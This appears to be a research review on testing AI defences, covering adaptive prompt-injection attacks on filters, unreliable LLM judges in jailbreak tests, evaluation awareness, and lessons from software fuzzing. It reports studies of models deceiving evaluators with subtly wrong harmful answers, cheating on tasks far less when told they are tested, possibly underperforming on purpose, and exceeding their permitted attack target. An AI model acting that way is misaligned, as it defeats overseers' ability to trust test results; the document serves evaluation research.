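Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large computing budgets, full knowledge of each defence and feedback on every attempt because they were testing whether the defences work at all. Real attackers may rarely have these advantages. The researchers accept that a defence can rely on the amount of computation needed to break it, but only if that is more than current technology can supply, as with good encryption.

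In their search tests, the median successful attack took between 13 and 110 queries, depending on the model and defence. The attackers were allowed 800 queries, but most needed far fewer, and a determined outsider could make a hundred attempts.

A stronger reason for doubt is that real attackers may get less feedback. When Nasr and colleagues attacked the filters, their search had access to each filter's confidence score. Someone who sends a hostile email to a company's AI agent may never learn what the agent did with it. They could practise on a copy of the same product, but only if one is available.

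A weak defence may also be worth having if it makes attacks harder. Adding PIGuard to MetaSecAlign lowered the search attack's success rate from 96% to 64% and raised the median number of queries from 37 to 93. This matters much more if every failed attempt could set off an alarm than if the attacker can practise in private. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are useful against unsophisticated attacks, but object to calling such a defence robust.

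### What a robustness figure needs to state

The 2019 guidelines by Carlini and colleagues ask developers to state the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities before reporting any result. Without these, nobody can tell what would count as breaking the defence. An attack that ignores the stated limits may still be useful research, but it does not refute the claim. Together with the re-tests, the guidelines suggest that a published figure should come with the following:

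- The attack and its settings, including whether anybody adapted it to this defence and whether the defence had trained against it.
- The number of attempts, what the attacker saw after each one, and whether the figure is a share of attempts or of goals.
- A curve of success against budget. Carlini and colleagues suggest checking that doubling the number of steps no longer helps.
- The name of the underlying model, and the same attack's success rate against that model without the defence.
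- How well the system does its ordinary work with the defence switched on.

Suppose the shop adds a filter to protect its PIN and announces that none of 500 known attacks got through. The filter may work, the model might have refused without the filter, or the attacks may be out of date.

A more useful report would describe an attacker that knew how the filter worked, read every reply and had up to 800 messages in each of 50 scenarios. With the filter on, it got the PIN in 3 scenarios and made no further progress after 300 messages. With the filter off, it got the PIN in 48 scenarios. The filter also blocked 2% of ordinary customers' messages. The 48 successes matter most because they show that the attacker could find the failures the filter is supposed to prevent.

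## Deciding whether an attack succeeded, and targets that recognise a test

The shop can trust its count of successful attacks because code checks each reply for the PIN. When another language model has to judge the replies, its mistakes can make the result misleading, even if the attacker is very strong. The result can also be misleading if the target recognises the test and behaves differently than it would with real users.

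### Judges that guide the attack

Some attackers use a judge during the attack to score each reply and pick the most promising attempt. Panfilov and colleagues tested how much this judge's ability matters. They ran the same attack procedure with different judges, using two small attackers, a Vicuna model and a Llama 3 model. Afterwards, they used a separate HarmBench classifier to determine which replies counted as successes.

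More capable judges agreed better with the HarmBench classifier. They also picked better attacks, so when only the top-ranked attempt counted, the success rate rose with the judge's capability. But the success rate within 25 attempts hardly changed, because the classifier checked every attempt, whatever its rank. Panfilov and colleagues conclude that testers don't need an expensive judge inside the attack, since they can pick out the successes later.

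That works only if something can recognise the successes later. The experiment never varied the HarmBench classifier, so it doesn't show what happens when the final verdict is wrong. Code can recognise a leaked PIN perfectly, but it may take a chemist to tell whether instructions for making a toxin would work.

*Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* reports that some leading models answered harmful requests with text that sounded dangerous but contained subtle errors that made it harmless in practice. These answers fooled every judge in the study that read only the target's output, and more capable models were better at writing them. Simple detectors that read the target's internal activity caught them, but outside testers rarely have access to that activity.

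### How often judges are wrong

Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, gave eight judges the same replies and the same instructions. The replies came from two targets, each of which had answered 900 jailbreak attempts. The judges sorted them into refusals, evasions, compliance and gibberish, and disagreed widely about how often the targets had complied:

| Judge | Compliance by Qwen2.5-7B | Compliance by Gemma-3-12B |
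|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.7% | 0.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.1% | 5.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 12.2% | 7.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.9% | 14.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.0% | 19.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 22.7% | 17.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 24.8% | 18.2% |

The Llama-3.1-8B judge didn't find a single successful attack in the Gemma replies. It still agreed with the reference judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, 78% of the time, because most of the replies were plain refusals. A developer who relied on the Llama judge would have concluded that every attack had failed, no matter how strong the attacker was.

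The three smallest judges mostly labelled harmful answers as evasion, especially when the target had presented the content as fiction or history. Size doesn't fully explain the differences between judges, since gpt-oss-20b found slightly more compliance than the much larger gpt-oss model. Human annotators also labelled about 190 of the replies. Their labels imply compliance rates of 27% and 28%, compared with 17% and 15% from the reference judge on the same replies, so even a fairly capable judge may miss many successes. As an easy check, Bin Safi suggests publishing how many replies the judge put in each category. Somebody should read the evasions if there are hundreds of them and no compliance.

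Judges can also report too many successes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges with human labels on 6,642 answers from four open models. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance. One judge was the HarmBench classifier that Panfilov and colleagues used. Its accuracy on answers to plain harmful requests was 45% for one target and 58% for another.

These figures describe hard cases, because the researchers labelled only answers that another judge had flagged as harmful, which left out the plain refusals that most judges handle easily. Panfilov and colleagues' results suggest that the classifier does much better on ordinary replies. If it had flagged half of all harmless answers, 25 attempts would have produced at least one false success on nearly every request, but the measured success rate stayed at or below 20% against targets far more capable than the attacker.

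*A Coin Flip for Safety* also found that judge errors inflate some attacks' success rates more than others'. On one small model, an attack that makes many random attempts had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest once the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of flagged answers that people had confirmed. This correction is rough because it ignores successes that the judge missed. Using several judges didn't solve the problem, since on some requests they agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong.

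Smaller checks of automated judges against human labels have had mixed results. In *ATTCK-R* (2026), two cybersecurity students labelled 300 conversations, and the researchers estimated that their judge wrongly flagged about 12% of harmless conversations and missed about 15% of violations. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports closer agreement, with people calling 136 of 300 answers unsafe and the judge calling 150 unsafe, though errors in opposite directions could cancel out in these totals. *MultiBreak* (2026) compared two judges. One flagged many harmless answers, and the other rarely did so but agreed less with people overall.

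A judge's verdict can also depend on factors unrelated to the reply's harmfulness. Gupta, Nair and colleagues found in *Context Over Content* that judges' verdicts on identical replies shifted when the judges were told what the verdict would mean for the tested model. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that GPT-4o accepted nearly empty answers to reasoning questions as correct up to 35% of the time.

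### When false alarms outnumber real failures

A judge with a low error rate can still be wrong about most of the failures it reports. Suppose a target fails on 1% of attempts, and the judge catches every failure but also flags 2% of harmless replies. In 10,000 attempts, there are 100 real failures and 9,900 harmless replies. The judge flags all 100 failures and 198 harmless replies, so about two-thirds of its flags are wrong. The reported failure rate is about 3%, three times the true rate, even though the judge was right about 98% of the replies.

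With the error rates from *ATTCK-R*, the judge would find 85 of the 100 failures and raise 1,188 false alarms. These figures are only illustrative because the rates came from a different mix of conversations, but they show why testers need to measure a judge's error rates on the kind of replies it will grade.

Repeated attempts make the problem worse. If a target never fails and the judge wrongly flags 2% of its replies, a test with 25 attempts per goal will report success on about 40% of the goals, assuming the errors are independent. If a tester gives a weak attacker more attempts to compensate for its lack of skill, the measured success rate may rise through judge errors alone.

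People can remove the false alarms by reading the 298 flagged replies, which takes far less time than reading all 10,000. Missed failures are harder to find. If the judge had missed 15 of the 100, they would be scattered among about 9,700 unflagged replies, and someone who read 300 of these at random would probably find none. Testers of ordinary software have an easier time when a flaw crashes the program, because crashes are easy to detect.

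### When two success rates are comparable

Judge errors also affect comparisons between attackers or between targets. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two success rates can be compared only if they estimate the same quantity under comparable conditions and both estimates are valid.

To define what they are measuring, testers need to state what counts as success, which harmful goals they are sampling from, and what resources, information and limits the attacker has. Chouldechova and colleagues call this a threat model. They liken comparing results from mismatched threat models to comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one, which would be unfair however many patients were studied. The jailbreak comparison that took the best of 392 replies for one method and a single reply for the other has the same flaw.

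Even when the definitions match, the test may not measure what they describe. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the 160 supposedly harmful requests from the earlier study of 17 jailbreak methods. One is a question about how paid subscriptions to adult websites work, which most people would not consider dangerous. Of ten requests about political activities, they found only one whose answer would clearly break OpenAI's policy. A high success rate on such requests is weak evidence that a model is unsafe.

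They express the effect of judge errors with a formula for a test with one attempt per goal:

expected reported rate = TPR × *α* + FPR × (1 − *α*)

- *α* is the true success rate.
- TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of real successes that the judge flags.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of harmless replies that it flags.

In one example, attacks actually succeed half the time against each of two targets, and the judge classifies about 80% of each target's replies correctly. For target A, the judge flags 76% of the real successes and 16% of the harmless replies, so the reported success rate is 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 46%. For target B, it flags 90% and 30%, so the reported rate is 60%. B looks less safe than A only because the judge makes different errors on its replies.

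Chouldechova and colleagues cite researchers whose judges often misclassified a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 as harmful but rarely did so with other models. A judge's error rate can also vary between attacks, because some make the target produce confused text that the judge is more likely to misclassify. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore want testers to report the judge's errors separately for each target and each attack method.

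Testers who know both error rates can rearrange the formula to estimate *α*, but this works poorly when failures are rare. In the example with 10,000 attempts, the reported rate was 2.98%, and an FPR of 2% gives the correct answer of 1%. Testers who thought the FPR was 1% would calculate a true rate of 2%, and those who thought it was 3% would get roughly zero. Having people check the flagged replies is safer when failures are rare.

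### How often models recognise a test

Even a perfect judge can assess only what the target does during the test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. The researchers collected 413 records of evaluations and 333 of real conversations and coding sessions, then asked each model yes-or-no questions about where each record came from. Because wording affects models differently, they chose the questions that worked best for each model.

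They scored the models by the probability that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of three companies did better than its predecessors:

| Company | Scores, from oldest to newest model |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.76, 0.88, 0.89 |
| OpenAI | 0.78, 0.80, 0.83 |
| Google | 0.76, 0.87 |

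Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which the ability to recognise a test grew predictably with model size across four families of open models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that internal activity differed between tests and real use in all six models it examined, even though nobody had asked the models to classify anything.

The scores measure how well a model recognises a test when asked. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on how well it would do so unprompted, provided that it answers honestly. How often models mention being tested without being asked gives a lower limit. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites research in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet often recognised alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends, and understood their purpose. According to Li and colleagues, the model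 reasoned about being tested in up to a third of runs on some of these tests. Models that don't reason in writing mentioned being tested less than 1% of the time, but they may still have noticed.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Recognising a test matters for safety testing only if it changes what the target does. Anthropic measured this for its November 2026 system card on Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed records of automated audits, and a judge scored how strongly awareness of the test had shaped the model's choices. The judge linked awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of the records, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

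cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the card hardly estimates how the model's behaviour changed, in either direction or size. This is a fair criticism. If the model would have behaved well anyway, the audit's conclusions could still be right, but if it behaved well because it recognised the audit, they could be badly wrong. The 43% also depends on a judge whose error rate matters as much here as in any other test.

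An independent experiment by peralice, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), estimated the change on one task, which was designed to tempt models into cheating. Adding a line that described the task as part of a benchmark cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The result is also relevant to Mythos 5.2, because Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two 5.2 models as the same underlying model with different safeguards.

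The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. The added line is also much more explicit than the clues in an ordinary test. Still, a test as obvious to Fable 5.2 as the one with that line would miss about four fifths of the cheating. The 34% may be too low, because the task was artificial even without the line. Fable 5.2 still cheated on a control task that had exploitable flaws but was not designed as a trap.

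Other evidence is less worrying. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are in a test. It also cites Nayan and colleagues, who found that a model's skill at spotting tests does not determine whether it acts on what it notices or how well it can control whether it does. Developers therefore can't tell from the recognition rate alone how inaccurate a test's results are.

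Recognising a test can also make a target look worse. OpenAI describes how a model might realise that it is in an alignment test but wrongly conclude that the test rewards following every instruction, including dangerous ones. A model might also do something harmful because it believes a simulation has no real consequences. In tests of ability, it may deliberately underperform.

A perfect score is especially hard to interpret when the model may have recognised the test. OpenAI tested whether models facing a very hard or impossible task would go beyond the target they had permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Astra may have learned to respect such limits, or it may have recognised the test. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that an absence of observed failures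 does not establish reliability, and that readers should consider the results alongside its findings on evaluation awareness. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model it was testing appeared to recognise the evaluation.

### Making tests more realistic

The attacker's capability may also affect whether the target recognises a test. In many tests, the attacker invents the whole situation, including the emails, files and tool results that the target sees. A weak attacker may write colleagues who contradict each other or a company whose records don't add up, and a more capable target is more likely to notice these flaws. If the target then behaves well, the attacker reports no failure, although the same attack might have worked in a convincing setting. This is a plausible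 inference, but none of these studies tested it by varying the capability of the model that wrote the scenarios.

Whether the target recognises the test probably matters less for a simple jailbreak. If the target gives out working instructions for a weapon, the failure is real even if it recognised the test. Recognition is a bigger problem when the attacker finds nothing, or when the test is about how an agent behaves unsupervised.

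Developers can avoid inventing the scenario by starting from real use. Li and colleagues describe a method from OpenAI that removes the last reply from a real conversation and has the model under test write a new one. They tried it with conversations from six models, replacing up to nine of the final messages. Traces of the original model remained no matter how many messages they replaced. Conversations that Claude models had originally written looked more like real use than those from GPT or Gemini models, whichever company's model was judging.

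A test built from another model's conversations can therefore seem more or less artificial for reasons unrelated to the scenario. Li and colleagues recommend using real conversations from the same family of models. A developer testing a model before release has no real conversations from that model, but may have some from earlier versions.

Some automated auditing agents can rewind a conversation when the target says it suspects a test, then continue it differently. This removes the obvious cases but not those in which the target recognises the test without saying so.

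Researchers can also intervene in the target itself. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes how Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. The result is encouraging, but the researchers had created the behaviour themselves and knew what to look for. The method also requires access to the model's internals, so outside testers usually can't use it.

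*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovarik, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that testers should allow for the possibility that a model understands its situation and reasons strategically about it. As a practical step towards this, Li and colleagues recommend publishing, with each test's results, how easily models can recognise that test.

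## What fuzzing studies show about simple attackers with large budgets

Software is a good place to study attackers with large budgets and little ability, because an ordinary program can't recognise a test and many of its failures are easy to detect. A fuzzer is an extreme example of such an attacker. It runs a program on very many machine-generated inputs and checks for crashes, with almost no understanding of what the program does. Even so, *When Should We Stop Testing?* (Lee and Böhme) reports that Google's OSS-Fuzz service had found 36,000 bugs and 10,000 vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could exploit) in 1,000 open-source projects by August 2023. *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs* (Ding and Le Goues) examined 23,907 bugs found by the service and concluded that it often caught bugs quickly and that developers often fixed them quickly.

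### How a fuzzer searches

Most modern fuzzers track coverage, meaning which parts of the program's code have run. The fuzzer starts with a few sample inputs, called seeds, such as small image files. It picks one, changes it at random and runs the program on the result. If the changed input reaches code that no earlier input reached, the fuzzer saves it to change further. Otherwise it discards the input. The fuzzer often repeats this process more than a thousand times a second.

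In a talk for It Will Never Work in Theory, the software-testing researcher Marcel Böhme shows how much coverage feedback helps a fuzzer. His tiny example program crashes only when it receives the four characters "bad!". Each character can take 256 values, so a fuzzer that guesses all four at random needs about 4.3 billion inputs on average. But the program checks the characters one at a time, and each correct character leads to new code, so a coverage-guided fuzzer can save "b" followed by three wrong characters and build on it. A random change to one character has a 1 in 1,024 chance of putting the right value in the right place. The fuzzer must also pick the right saved input to change, and the number to choose from grows from one to four. The average total is 1,024 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4), or about 10,000 inputs.

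A more sophisticated tool can read the code, work out what each path requires and find the crash in about three inputs. But this analysis is slow, and a simple fuzzer can find more bugs by trying far more inputs in the same time. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees, Ruef and colleagues, 2018) cites a comparison in which AFL, a popular coverage-guided fuzzer, found 68 bugs in 24 hours, while an analysis tool called angr found 16 in the same programs.

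Fuzzing results are also easy to check. The computer detects a crash automatically, and a developer can usually confirm it by running the same input again. Developers often build the program with extra checks that force a crash when it misuses memory, which exposes errors that would otherwise go unnoticed.

Checking for crashes is still an imperfect way to find bugs. Some crashes don't happen again when a developer reruns the input. Shirai and Nourry (2026) found that this is more common in programs written in Go and rare in those written in Rust. A fuzzer that looks only for crashes will also miss a bug that shows one customer's data to another without crashing the program.

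### What the next flaw costs

OSS-Fuzz's totals don't show how much more a larger budget would find. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, studied this on almost 300 open-source programs with two coverage-guided fuzzers, AFL and Google's LibFuzzer, using more than four years of processor time. They concluded that twice as many machines find the same flaws in half the time, but that each additional flaw found within a fixed time multiplies the number of machines needed.

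The reason is that some flaws are far easier to hit than others. If a random input triggers flaw *i* with probability *p*ᵢ, the expected number of flaws found after *n* inputs is

*S*(*n*) = sum over all flaws of [1 − (1 − *p*ᵢ)^*n*].

This pattern comes from applying the formula for repeated attempts to each flaw and adding up the results. If one input in a thousand triggers the easiest flaw, one in ten thousand triggers the next, one in a hundred thousand the one after that, and so on, a fuzzer needs about ten times as many inputs to find each further flaw. Böhme and Falk simulated a thousand flaws spread out in roughly this way and got the same pattern as in their data. The pattern would not appear if all the flaws were equally hard to trigger, or if only one remained. For any single flaw, doubling a small budget roughly doubles the chance of finding it.

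Böhme and Falk simulated extra machines by running each campaign once at normal speed and dividing the recorded times, so that six hours on one machine counted as 45 minutes on eight. Halving every recorded time necessarily halves the time to find any given flaw, so the data can't test the claim that twice the machines find the same flaws twice as fast. That claim rests on a mathematical argument, which holds for fuzzers that draw every input independently. The exponential increase in machine time needed to find new flaws is a real observation, because it reflects how discoveries slowed during the campaigns.

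The rescaling also assumes that machines share everything they learn instantly and without overhead. In a small test with 32 fuzzers running in parallel, coverage-guided fuzzers that didn't share their saved inputs did little better than random ones. Real costs should therefore be higher than the rescaled ones.

Most of the evidence concerns code coverage, which is easier to measure than flaws. The direct evidence on vulnerabilities comes from 25 programs, each with at least one known vulnerability. With the fuzzer AFL, the number of saved inputs followed the expected pattern closely in three of six programs and grew even more slowly in the other three. Coverage of libxml2, a library that reads XML, rose unexpectedly late in the campaign. When Böhme and Falk extended that campaign to 90 days, they found two phases, each with its own steady rate. A search that seems to have settled into a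 slow pace can therefore speed up again.

### Checking the 25,000-machine example

Böhme and Falk use an imagined case to illustrate how much computing power it takes to find more bugs. Google fuzzes its software on 25,000 machines for a month and finds nothing new. It then uses 2.5 million machines for a month, finds five critical bugs and fixes them. They estimate that an attacker who then runs the same fuzzer on 5 million machines for a month has at most about a 15% chance of finding another critical bug. With 250 million machines, the attacker would find at most five more.

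The paper does not derive the 15%. It matches log 2 / log 100 = 0.15, the share of a hundredfold increase that one doubling covers on a logarithmic scale. But in the example, a hundredfold increase yields five bugs, not one, so a doubling should yield 5 × 0.15 = 0.75 bugs on average. If the bugs turn up independently, the chance of finding at least one is about 53%.

Even this estimate may be too low, because it treats the attacker's month as if it extended Google's campaign to twice its size. An attacker who starts from scratch draws new random inputs, so the two campaigns together have three times as many inputs as Google's alone. By the same rule, the attacker would find about 1.2 bugs that Google had missed, with a 70% chance of finding at least one. An attacker with only as many machines as Google would still have a 53% chance, because which of the rarer bugs each campaign hits is a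 matter of luck.

The example still shows that extra machines are poor value, since Google paid for a hundred times as many and found five bugs. But it is less reassuring about attackers than the 15% suggests, because a developer who has fixed everything a random search found should expect another search of similar size to find something else.

Böhme and Falk conclude that developers should build better fuzzers instead of adding machines. Cornelius Aschermann, a practitioner they quote, points out that better feedback or better ways of changing inputs can reduce the work needed to find a bug by orders of magnitude. Another commenter concluded that fuzzing everything a little finds the easy flaws with little effort.

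### The risk that remains after a clean campaign

When a fuzzing campaign stops finding failures, the developer has to decide what that shows about the target's failure rate. The simplest estimate uses only the number of trials. If a target fails on a share *p* of inputs, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For 10,000 trials, this chance is 5% when *p* is about 0.03%. A higher failure rate would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time, so a tester who sees none in 10,000 trials can say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most about 0.03%.

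For the shop with the secret PIN, 10,000 clean messages are therefore consistent with up to 300 leaks in the next million messages of the same kind. The bound also applies only to messages drawn the way the tester drew them. If the tester's attacker wrote polite requests in English, the result doesn't limit how often the model fails when a customer writes in another language or hides the request in a poem. Testing another million polite requests would tighten the bound but still wouldn't cover those cases.

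Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, takes a less obvious approach from ecology. Biologists who survey insects in a rainforest never catch every species, but they can estimate how many they have missed from the number they caught only once. If many species appear once in the sample, there are probably many more that don't appear at all. Böhme treats each input as a captured insect and each path through the program as a species. The estimated chance that the next input reveals a new path is then

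paths seen exactly once / inputs tried.

This is the Good–Turing estimate. A new crash would count as a new species, so the estimate is also an upper bound on the residual risk, which is the chance that the next input causes a new crash.

Böhme ran AFL for a week on libjpeg-turbo, a widely used library for reading images. The figures for the first day show why testers need such an estimate:

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
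|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Crashes | 0 | 0 |
| Time since the last new path | 18 minutes | 31 seconds |
| Paths seen exactly once | 447 | 95 |
| Estimated chance that the next input finds a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |

New paths had become about nine times rarer, but a tester who watched only the time since the last discovery would have thought the search was speeding up. After a week and 973 million inputs, AFL had found 5,392 of an estimated 5,408 reachable paths but still no crash.

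For the same campaign, which had no crashes in 124.8 million inputs, the simpler calculation puts an upper limit of about 0.024 in a million on the crash rate, roughly a thirtieth of the Good–Turing figure. But both methods assume that the fuzzer keeps drawing inputs in the same way, and a coverage-guided fuzzer changes its inputs based on earlier results. Unlike a record of no crashes, the count of rare paths at least shows whether the program is still doing things that the tester has never seen.

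*Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) shows that the Good–Turing method can greatly overstate the risk when testers apply it to individual pieces of code. In the paper's invented example, the hundredth input enters a long stretch of code that no earlier input had reached. This brings the number of pieces that have run exactly once to 1,021, and dividing by 100 inputs gives 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the inputs that reached at least one such piece. Three inputs did, so the estimate is 3%. On eight real programs, their method's typical error was a fifth of the old method's.

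Overstating the risk only wastes testing time, but coverage feedback may cause the more dangerous error of understating it. In *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026) note that a coverage-guided fuzzer becomes more likely to reach a given piece of code as a campaign goes on, and that existing estimates of how much code it can eventually reach tend to be too low. They have published a plan for testing whether the feedback causes this, by comparing guided and purely random fuzzers and by using artificial programs in which every piece of code is reachable.

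None of these corrections extends an estimate to inputs the fuzzer would never produce. Böhme states in a footnote that all the statistical claims hold only for inputs AFL can generate from the seeds and changes available to it.

### How researchers misjudged fuzzers

It has proved difficult to show that a new fuzzer is better than the old ones. Klees and colleagues examined 32 papers and found problems in every evaluation. They then used more than 50,000 processor hours to compare AFL with AFLFast, a newer version, and see whether these problems could change the conclusions.

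A single run can rank two fuzzers wrongly. In one pair of runs on the same program, AFL found about 1,200 crashing inputs and AFLFast about 800, but over 30 runs the typical figures were 400 for AFL and nearly 1,250 for AFLFast. More than half of the fuzzing papers reviewed seemed to rely on single runs. The length of a run also mattered. On another program, AFL had found no crashes after 13 hours and AFLFast nearly 40, but by 24 hours AFL had found 39 and AFLFast 52. The starting inputs made an even larger difference. AFLFast found more than 1,000 crashing inputs in one program when it started from an empty file, but only 24 when it started from a small real one.

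Crash counts were misleading even after researchers used automatic rules to remove duplicates, which arise because many inputs can trigger the same flaw. Klees and colleagues checked one such rule by applying every later repair to an old program and seeing which crashes disappeared. The rule had counted 57,142 "unique" crashes, but nine repairs fixed all of them. Compared with AFL, AFLFast found far more of these "unique" crashes but was only slightly more likely to find more actual bugs in a run than AFL did.

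The problem persisted after guidelines were published. *SoK* (Schloegel, Bars and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 150 fuzzing papers published between 2018 and 2023 and found that 63% used no statistical test and 73% gave no measure of uncertainty. Some papers that did run a test used too few trials to detect a difference. With three runs of each fuzzer, for example, the usual test can never show a significant difference at the 5% level, because all three runs of one fuzzer would beat all three runs of the other by chance one time in ten.

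They also checked 339 official vulnerability identifiers that 35 of the papers claimed as evidence of real-world impact. Developers had fixed or acknowledged 43% of these and ignored another 20%, sometimes because the project had been abandoned years earlier. A further 11% were invalid. The remaining 26% could not yet be inspected, so the true share of sound claims may be higher than 43%.

Schloegel and colleagues then tried to reproduce results from eight papers and could not fully support the claims of any. They had picked papers whose evaluations had caught their attention, so this is not a failure rate for the whole field. The individual mistakes are still instructive:

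- MemLock's developers had quietly lowered a memory limit in one target, and the fuzzer found the reported crashes only with the lowered limit. On three other targets it produced far more "unique" crashes than AFL but found three bugs to AFL's four.
- DARWIN, which won a distinguished-paper award, chooses its changes to inputs by an evolutionary method. When Schloegel and colleagues replaced this method with random choice, they found no significant difference in performance.
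- FuzzJIT's developers reported that it covered up to 33% more code than a rival. In the new tests it covered between 2% and 12% less. The original comparison may have used an outdated version of the rival.

In the wider review, 5% of the papers divided computing resources unfairly between fuzzers. This is a milder form of a problem that Chouldechova and colleagues criticised in jailbreak research, where attacks were compared after different numbers of attempts. Fuzzing researchers made these errors even though a crash is far easier to recognise than a harmful answer, so AI testers have at least as much reason to repeat their runs and compare against simple baselines.

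### Flaws that survived fuzzing

Even a correctly measured campaign can miss serious flaws for years. Gaynor's *Notes on fuzzing ImageMagick and GraphicsMagick* describes adding these two related image-processing programs to OSS-Fuzz in 2017 and 2018. Both had already been widely fuzzed and reviewed by experts, and one experienced researcher had judged that no trivial flaws remained for fuzzers to find. OSS-Fuzz found security problems in each program within hours, and eventually more than 425 across the two. The attacker was still a fuzzer, so a change in the set-up was enough to show that the programs were less safe than they had seemed.

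OSS-Fuzz also misses flaws. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* describes a security researcher's audit of popular projects, some of which still contained serious vulnerabilities after years in the service. GitHub Security Lab also describes flaws in GStreamer, a media library, that a researcher found after building a generator for MP4 video files. Random changes usually break the strict structure of such a file, so the program rejects it before reaching the flawed code.

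Language models have recently helped find other old flaws. In November 2024, Google reported that OSS-Fuzz had found a flaw that had probably existed for two decades in OpenSSL, the encryption library that much of the internet depends on. A language model had written a new harness, the small piece of code that passes a fuzzer's inputs to one part of a program, and an ordinary fuzzer then did the searching. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

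A larger budget would have helped little in either case. The older harnesses never let the fuzzer reach the flawed part of OpenSSL, and a fuzzer cannot find bugs in code it cannot reach (Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues, 2023, *Reachable Coverage*). In FFmpeg, the tests repeatedly ran the right line, but without the particular values that would make it fail, and coverage feedback does not reward getting closer to those values once the line has run. Both cases required some understanding of the program, which the language models supplied.

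These cases show that when one kind of attack finds no flaws for a long time, that is weak evidence that another kind would find none. They can't be used to estimate how often fuzzing misses flaws, because people publish the striking discoveries and nobody knows how many flaws remain.

### How far the comparison with AI targets goes

Much of this also applies to AI systems. The random changes that Hughes and colleagues used against chatbots resembled fuzzing, and Biroli's uneven barriers correspond to flaws that differ in how hard they are to find.

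The most obvious difference between fuzzing software and attacking an AI system is the judge that decides whether an attempt succeeded. AFL tried 124.8 million inputs in a day because the computer could check each result instantly. Over that many attempts, a judge that wrongly flags 2% of harmless replies would raise about 2.5 million false alarms, too many for people to read. Running a large language model is also far more expensive than running an image library. Brute force therefore works best against AI targets when code can recognise the failure, as with a leaked PIN.

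An attacker on a language model may also lack feedback as useful as code coverage. In the "bad!" example, feedback on partial progress reduced the search from 4.3 billion inputs to 10,000. A flat refusal gives the attacker little such feedback, and outsiders often can't see the output scores that would help. Researchers have no agreed list of a language model's behaviours, so they can't say that a test covered 99.7% of what the attacker could reach, as Böhme could for libjpeg-turbo.

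Software and language models differ even more in how they can be repaired. When a programmer corrects faulty lines of code, every input that depended on them no longer causes a crash, so nine repairs could deal with 57,142 crashing inputs. The exponential growth in the effort needed to find new flaws then helps the defender, because each repair permanently removes one of the easier flaws and leaves the attacker with harder ones. A developer can't correct a line in a language model to stop it giving dangerous advice. Training may protect the model only against the known attacks, as happened with the Go programs. If the easy failures come back in a slightly different form, the effort required of the attacker doesn't rise in the same way.

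Finally, a program such as libjpeg-turbo processes an image the same way whether it comes from a fuzzer or a web browser, so a failure rate measured in testing also holds in use if the images are similar. A language model may respond differently to the same request if something suggests that it is being tested. In that case, 10,000 trials without a failure would bound the failure rate only for requests that look like tests to the model, even if the tester had closely copied the wording of real users.

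## The Cyber Grand Challenge and the AI Cyber Challenge

When a fuzzer stops finding flaws in an ordinary program, nobody knows how many remain. Contest organisers can plant flaws and count the ones that every attacker missed. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) has run two such contests between fully automatic systems. The Cyber Grand Challenge ended in August 2016, and the AI Cyber Challenge, whose systems also used language models, ended in August 2025.

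### How the 2016 contest worked

Each system had to find flaws in programs it had never seen, prove them with working attacks and repair them, all without human help. In the June 2015 qualifier, 28 systems had 24 hours to work on 131 programs. LegitBS's *What is Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016) says the systems together found flaws in "more than 99" of them, and other accounts give exactly 99. The security firm Trail of Bits reported in *How We Fared in the Cyber Grand Challenge* (2015) that its own system found flaws in 65. The other systems therefore found flaws in at least 34 programs in which Trail of Bits's system found none.

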